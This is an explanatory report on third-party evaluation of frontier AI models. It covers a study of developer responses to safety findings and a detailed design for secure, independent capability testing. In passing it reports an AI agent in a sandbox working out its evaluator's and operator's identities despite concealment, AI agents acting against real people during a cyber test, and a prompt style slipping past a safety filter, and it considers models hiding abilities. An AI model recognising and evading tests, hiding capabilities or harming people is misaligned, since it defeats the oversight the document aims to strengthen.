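*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Harvard's Belfer Center, provides evidence on that condition. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 showed a possible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks, in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant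 risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly announced it and linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep the details of a safeguard secret, but they can usually say that they have fixed a reported problem without explaining how. Anthropic did more than that in June, when it announced a new classifier for the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. If companies rarely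 disclose fixes, outsiders can't tell whether a reported problem has been fixed.

The study also covers only published reports, so the 1,120 exclude any finding that a contract kept secret. Companies may have fixed many of those hidden problems, or may have been least willing to publish the ones they hadn't fixed, so including them could raise or lower the 86%.

The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. The November pilot includes some of these procedures. Under OpenAI's principles, a developer gets time to fix a problem before publication, but the terms Transluce lists don't require the developer to say what it fixed. OpenAI could agree to publish a response to each serious finding by a set date, even if only to disagree.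 Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could then check what OpenAI had done about the first one.

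## A worked design for an evaluation environment

Suppose a public institute has 400 secret questions about one dangerous capability, and a developer has an unreleased model. The institute wants to know whether the model's answers would help someone cause serious harm. Experts have to read the answers because this judgment can't be automated. The developer supplies a helpful-only version of the model. The questions are ordinary prompts, and the model gets no tools.

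If each question took a specialist ten hours to write and check, the test set took 4,000 hours, or more than two years of work for one person. Some questions might also help an attacker even without the answers.

### Four possible settings

The institute could run the test in any of four settings. The table shows who could read each kind of material before publication, counting the graders as part of the institute.

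| Setting | Questions and replies | Weights | Scores | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with retention terms | Institute, developer and any company that runs the gateway | Developer | Institute | The developer and gateway company, not to keep or read the text |
| Secure room at the developer | Institute, and the developer's administrators if they choose to look | Developer | Institute, and the same administrators if grading happens there | The administrators |
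| Weights held by the institute | Institute | Developer and institute | Institute | The institute, to keep thieves out |
| Enclave on a third company's cloud | Institute | Developer | Institute | The chip makers, the code's reviewer and the data centre's guards |

The API is the easiest to arrange, but only a promise protects the questions, and safety classifiers are likely to flag this test in particular. A secure room would suit a developer that doesn't want replies to leave the building, but it does little to protect the questions.

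If the institute holds the model's weights, the test questions are as secure as the institute's own systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. The developer's main worry would be theft of the weights. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Anthropic let Claude run on a top-secret government network, but most institutes don't have such a network.

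The enclave is the best choice because it lets the fewest people read anything, and most of the people both sides must trust have no stake in the result. The latter holds only with a cloud that neither side owns, unlike the one in the Gemini pilots. The developer must also let an outsider read the code that runs its model, and the model must fit in the enclave. If either condition fails, the institute could use the API instead, send only 100 of its questions and assume they are no longer secret.

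### Approval and staff

The institute and the developer should sign an agreement before there is a model to test, since project approval alone can take months, as it does at ONS. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement cover access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It also warns that evaluators may not be able to predict all the access they will need. The agreement should therefore let the institute request more access and state in its report what the developer refused.

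It should also cover the developer's next few models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. An institute that has to negotiate each test separately might soften a report in order to be invited back.

The test needs five expert graders, a chief grader and two engineers. The developer can object to anyone who poses a security risk or has a conflict of interest, but it can't choose the graders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that developer control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the evaluator's independence, so the graders keep their notes on the institute's computers.

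AEF-1, the standard that Transluce is using at OpenAI, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its first version dates from December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The standard includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules leave large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and it is lenient about family and friends. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' fear of losing future access. In one hypothetical example, a developer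 offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation.

A public institute has no owners or donors of this kind, although its government may want good relations with the developer. To close the other gaps, the institute can require graders to declare any work for AI companies in the past three years, any shares in those companies, and any close relatives or friends who work at them. It can also forbid graders to discuss jobs with the developer or its competitors until a year after the test. This ban would put off some AI researchers, but the graders need to be experts in the dangerous subject, and many such experts work in universities or government laboratories.

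### The machines

The agreed list has 1,100 prompts. The institute asks 300 of its secret questions three times each, and adds 200 harmless questions from a public benchmark. The test then goes as follows:

1. The institute rents the enclave, and each side checks the chips' signatures itself.
2. A code reviewer accepted by both sides reads the developer's code and the institute's test software, builds both, and tells each side which fingerprints to expect.
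3. A different reviewer reads the prompts, confirms that they all belong to the agreed test and gives the developer the list's fingerprint.
4. The developer loads the weights, and the institute sends the encrypted prompts. The software rejects any prompt that isn't on the list and sends out nothing except encrypted replies, each up to an agreed length.
5. The institute receives the replies, and the enclave shuts down.

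The code reviewer never sees the questions, and the prompt reviewer never sees the code, so neither knows both sides' secrets. Because of the LiteLLM incident, both reviewers approve a fixed version of every software library.

The public questions help the institute check that the developer supplied the model it plans to sell. After the release, the institute asks them again through the ordinary API. If the model in the enclave got about 80% right, a gap of more than about eight points between the two scores would be hard to explain by chance, though the developer might have improved the model in the meantime.

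The engineers should also remove the institute's name from everything the model can read, to make the test harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it tried to hide such clues from an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity.

Graders read the replies in a locked room at the institute, on computers with no internet connection. They can't bring in phones or take out notes.

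### Dividing and grading the questions

The institute divides its 400 questions into four batches of 100, with the same mix of subjects in each. It can check that the batches are equally hard by running an open-weight model on all of them on its own computers, so the developer sees nothing. This avoids a problem with FrontierMath, where the held-out questions may have been easier than the rest.

The first test uses three batches. When the same developer has a new model, the institute uses the fourth batch with two of the old ones. If the old questions have leaked, the new model should do better on them than on the new ones. But with 200 old questions and 100 new ones, if the model gets around half right, the gap would have to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the comparison would detect only a serious leak. The institute then has to write 100 new questions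 to hold back for the next test.

Asking each question three times makes the test more sensitive. If a model has a 30% chance of giving a dangerous answer to a question, one attempt will reveal it 30% of the time, and three attempts will reveal it 66% of the time:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

This matters because an attacker can also keep trying.

Two experts grade each reply separately, and the chief grader settles any disagreement. Five graders can form ten pairs, so the institute gives each pair 30 questions. Each grader belongs to four pairs and sees 120 of the full 400 questions. If a question leaks from the grading room, the institute will know which two graders handled it. Before they start, all five should practise on the same retired questions so that they mark consistently.

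Each grader needs 60 hours to grade 360 replies at ten minutes each, or two working weeks at six hours a day. The graded replies would also make a good test for self-hosted grading models, which might do most of the grading in later rounds.

### A release rule without a veto

The published report should leave out the questions, anything that would help someone cause harm, and the developer's trade secrets. Neither side should have the final say on what to remove, so an independent release officer decides. The prompt reviewer can do this job, having already seen the questions. The rule has five parts:

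1. The institute writes the report and takes out its questions and any dangerous details.
2. The developer has five working days to read it. It can point out factual errors, and it can ask for a passage to be removed only if the passage would help someone copy the model, get round a safeguard or identify an unannounced product.
3. The release officer decides on each request within three working days. If the officer agrees, the institute rewrites the passage in less detail.
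4. Nobody can remove the overall score, the institute's judgment of how dangerous the model is, a description of the access it had, or a count of the redactions with the reason for each.
5. The institute publishes when the model is released or 90 days after the test, whichever comes first, even if the developer hasn't replied. If the model is still secret, the report names the developer but not the model.

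Suppose a draft says that the model gave a dangerous answer to 36 of the 300 questions, including all nine on one subject, and that one style of prompt got past a filter planned for the public version. The developer objects to the total and to the description of the prompt. The total stays, because embarrassment isn't a permitted reason for removing it. The officer accepts the second objection, so the report says only that one method got past a filter and that the developer has the details. The institute had already planned to combine the nine questions with those on another subject, because it reports separate scores only for groups of at least ten.

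The institute also compares each new figure with everything it has released before, as statistics agencies do. The developer receives only the scores in the report and is allowed one scored test for each version of its model.

The report can still be useful. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, recommends explaining why the evaluators created a test, which risks it covers and where its results apply. The institute can do that without quoting any test questions. It is harder to decide how much to say about methods, which a discussion summary from the AI Security Institute describes as an open question.

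The rule leaves the release officer with a lot of power. An officer who accepts too many requests could strip a report of nearly all the evidence for a worrying conclusion. As a check, the developer's board should get the evidence without the secret questions, and a regulator, if there is one, should get everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

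On a strict reading, the officer's power to make the institute rewrite a passage also conflicts with the call for "full editorial control" in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The institute does meet two of the letter's other conditions, that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. But an evaluator with full editorial control could publish a real trade secret by mistake, and few developers would accept that risk with an unreleased model.

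### Logs, deletion and leaks

The institute records each run in a public register, like OpenSAFELY's public log, and keeps a private log of who opened each reply. The developer sees only the number of prompts and the amount of data that left the enclave.

The institute keeps the encrypted replies for two years in case someone disputes the report. After grading, it splits the key with the release officer so that neither can read the replies alone. When the two years end, both destroy their parts of the key, which is easier than finding and deleting every copy of the replies. The computers in the grading room should not make automatic backups, so that nobody has to remember to delete them.

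If the institute finds a serious danger, it tells the developer within 48 hours what kind of danger it is and how severe, without revealing the question. This gives the developer time to work on a fix before the report comes out.

Anyone who discovers a leak has to tell both sides within 24 hours. What happens next depends on what leaked:

- **Questions:** The institute retires the affected batches and marks any later scores on them as unreliable.
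- **Replies:** The institute and the developer warn the authorities responsible for the dangerous subject and agree on what to tell the public.
- **Keys or passwords:** The institute replaces all of them at once, because attackers kept their access to Trivy after an incomplete replacement.
- **Weights:** The developer takes charge, and the institute hands over its logs.

The institute should practise these steps before the first test.

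### RUSI's risk categories

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and published it in May 2026. The framework lists seven security risks that arise when a developer gives outsiders access. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "High" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings below are for an evaluator who can send prompts and read replies.

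| Risk | Rating | Protection in this design |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying the weights, or training an imitation on the replies | Medium | The weights stay in the enclave, and the institute gets only 1,100 text replies |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Only the code reviewer sees the code, and the release officer removes technical details |
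| Model manipulation: altering the model | None given | The test software can't change the weights |
| Jailbreak: getting round the safeguards | High | The enclave accepts only prompts on the agreed list |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Graders work offline |
| Credential compromise: stealing a password or key | Medium | A stolen key can't be used to send new prompts |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts the test | Medium | The enclave shuts down |

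The matrix also lists weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. It rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, which is a good reason to keep the replies offline.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and ask others to improve them. Their paper excludes access by government regulators, so it may not cover a public institute, depending on the institute's powers. But the security advice would be much the same for any evaluator.

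The framework's main weakness is its limited coverage of the evaluator's secrets. Its seven risks don't include the developer learning the test questions. One recommended protection against capability reconstruction is for the developer to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which could expose the test. Another is a ban on logging data in a way that would help someone imitate the model. If too broad, this ban could stop an evaluator from keeping the replies it needs as evidence. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control and give none of their controls to evaluators alone.

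The project concentrated on the developer because it set out to study the risks of giving outsiders access, so this focus doesn't mean Google shaped the findings. Anyone using the matrix for a secret test should add an eighth risk, test exposure, and rate each setting for it. The API would rate high, and the enclave would rate low if an independent reviewer had read all the code.

### Assurance levels

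AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

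This design probably reaches only AAL-1, even though its security is stronger than usual. It tests one model for one capability and does not cover how the developer monitors its staff or uses the model internally. To reach AAL-2, the institute would also need to interview employees and examine records, as embedded evaluators do. The enclave might still help reach the higher levels later, because it makes some kinds of deception harder.

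*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends stating the conditions under which a finding holds and treating the finding as lapsed when those conditions change. The institute could state in its report that the result applies to one set of weights and lapses if the developer trains the model further. A change to the public version's safeguards wouldn't affect this test, because the helpful-only version doesn't have them.

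### Access under EU rules

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A Commission draft would specify that this includes the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the change. An institute could use these powers only if it was working for the Commission. The design would also work for a Commission test, and its list of permitted reasons for redactions would still be useful, because the power to see confidential information doesn't include permission to publish it.

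The Code of Practice covers outside evaluators more directly. Companies that sign it promise these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards. The Code doesn't define "appropriate", so a company could argue that access to the model's replies is enough.

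The design meets the Code's terms on model versions without safeguards, and the enclave enforces the promise not to store an evaluator's prompts and replies without permission. But the design gives no access to the model's internals. If the institute suspected that the model was hiding an ability, it could ask to run a probe inside the enclave and take out only yes-or-no results.

Signatories also have to keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations for the regulator. The developer can't describe questions it has never seen, but it could record the test's fingerprint and refer the regulator to the institute. The European Commission has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

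Outside the EU, a developer could refuse an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to agree.

### Cost and delay

Published accounts of secure evaluations give few prices, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If specialists cost $150 an hour, the 300 hours of grading would cost $45,000. Writing 100 new questions for the next test, at ten hours each, would cost another $150,000. Computing would cost much less. If each of the 1,100 replies takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's written reasoning, and the enclave produces 200 tokens per second, the run takes about 15 hours. Even at $100 an hour, that is about $1,500. The reviewers, engineers and lawyers would add to the total, especially the first time.

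Once the agreement and code reviews are in place, the test should take about a month:

| Stage | Working days |
|---|---|
| Running the test | 2 |
| Grading | 10 |
| Writing the report | 3 |
| Developer's comments | 5 |
| Release officer's decisions | 3 |

That comes to 23 working days, but the institute needs the model for only the first two. The developer can keep working on the model in the meantime, and will usually hear of any serious danger during the grading. By comparison, the 2026 US executive order gives agencies up to 30 days with a model.

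Building the environment will take much longer. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It reported the incident in August 2026 and was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several teams did this work with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and they were improving an existing system. A new institute should probably allow at least six months.

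### A cheaper version for low-risk tests

Most tests don't need an enclave. If the questions would do no harm in public, writing new ones after a leak is enough. At an hour per question and the same hourly rate, 100 replacements cost about $15,000. Negotiating and reviewing an enclave could easily cost more.

For such a test, the institute can use the developer's API with a zero-retention agreement and a key that expires after a week. It sends one batch of 100 questions and holds back the other three batches. With one reply to each question, the score has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is precise enough for a first look. The institute could expose fewer questions by using optstop, the UK institute's free tool for ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

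A self-hosted model grades the replies, and an expert also grades a random sample of 50, which takes about eight hours. If the model agrees with the expert on all 50, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The institute would need a larger sample if an error rate that high could change its conclusion.

Someone at the institute who didn't work on the test can act as release officer, and the developer gets three working days to comment instead of five. The permitted reasons for redactions and the public register stay the same. The whole test could take two weeks.

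The institute should first try a few questions on an open-weight model to check that the replies are harmless. If the developer's model still gives a dangerous answer, the institute should stop, move that reply to the grading room and run the remaining batches in the enclave.
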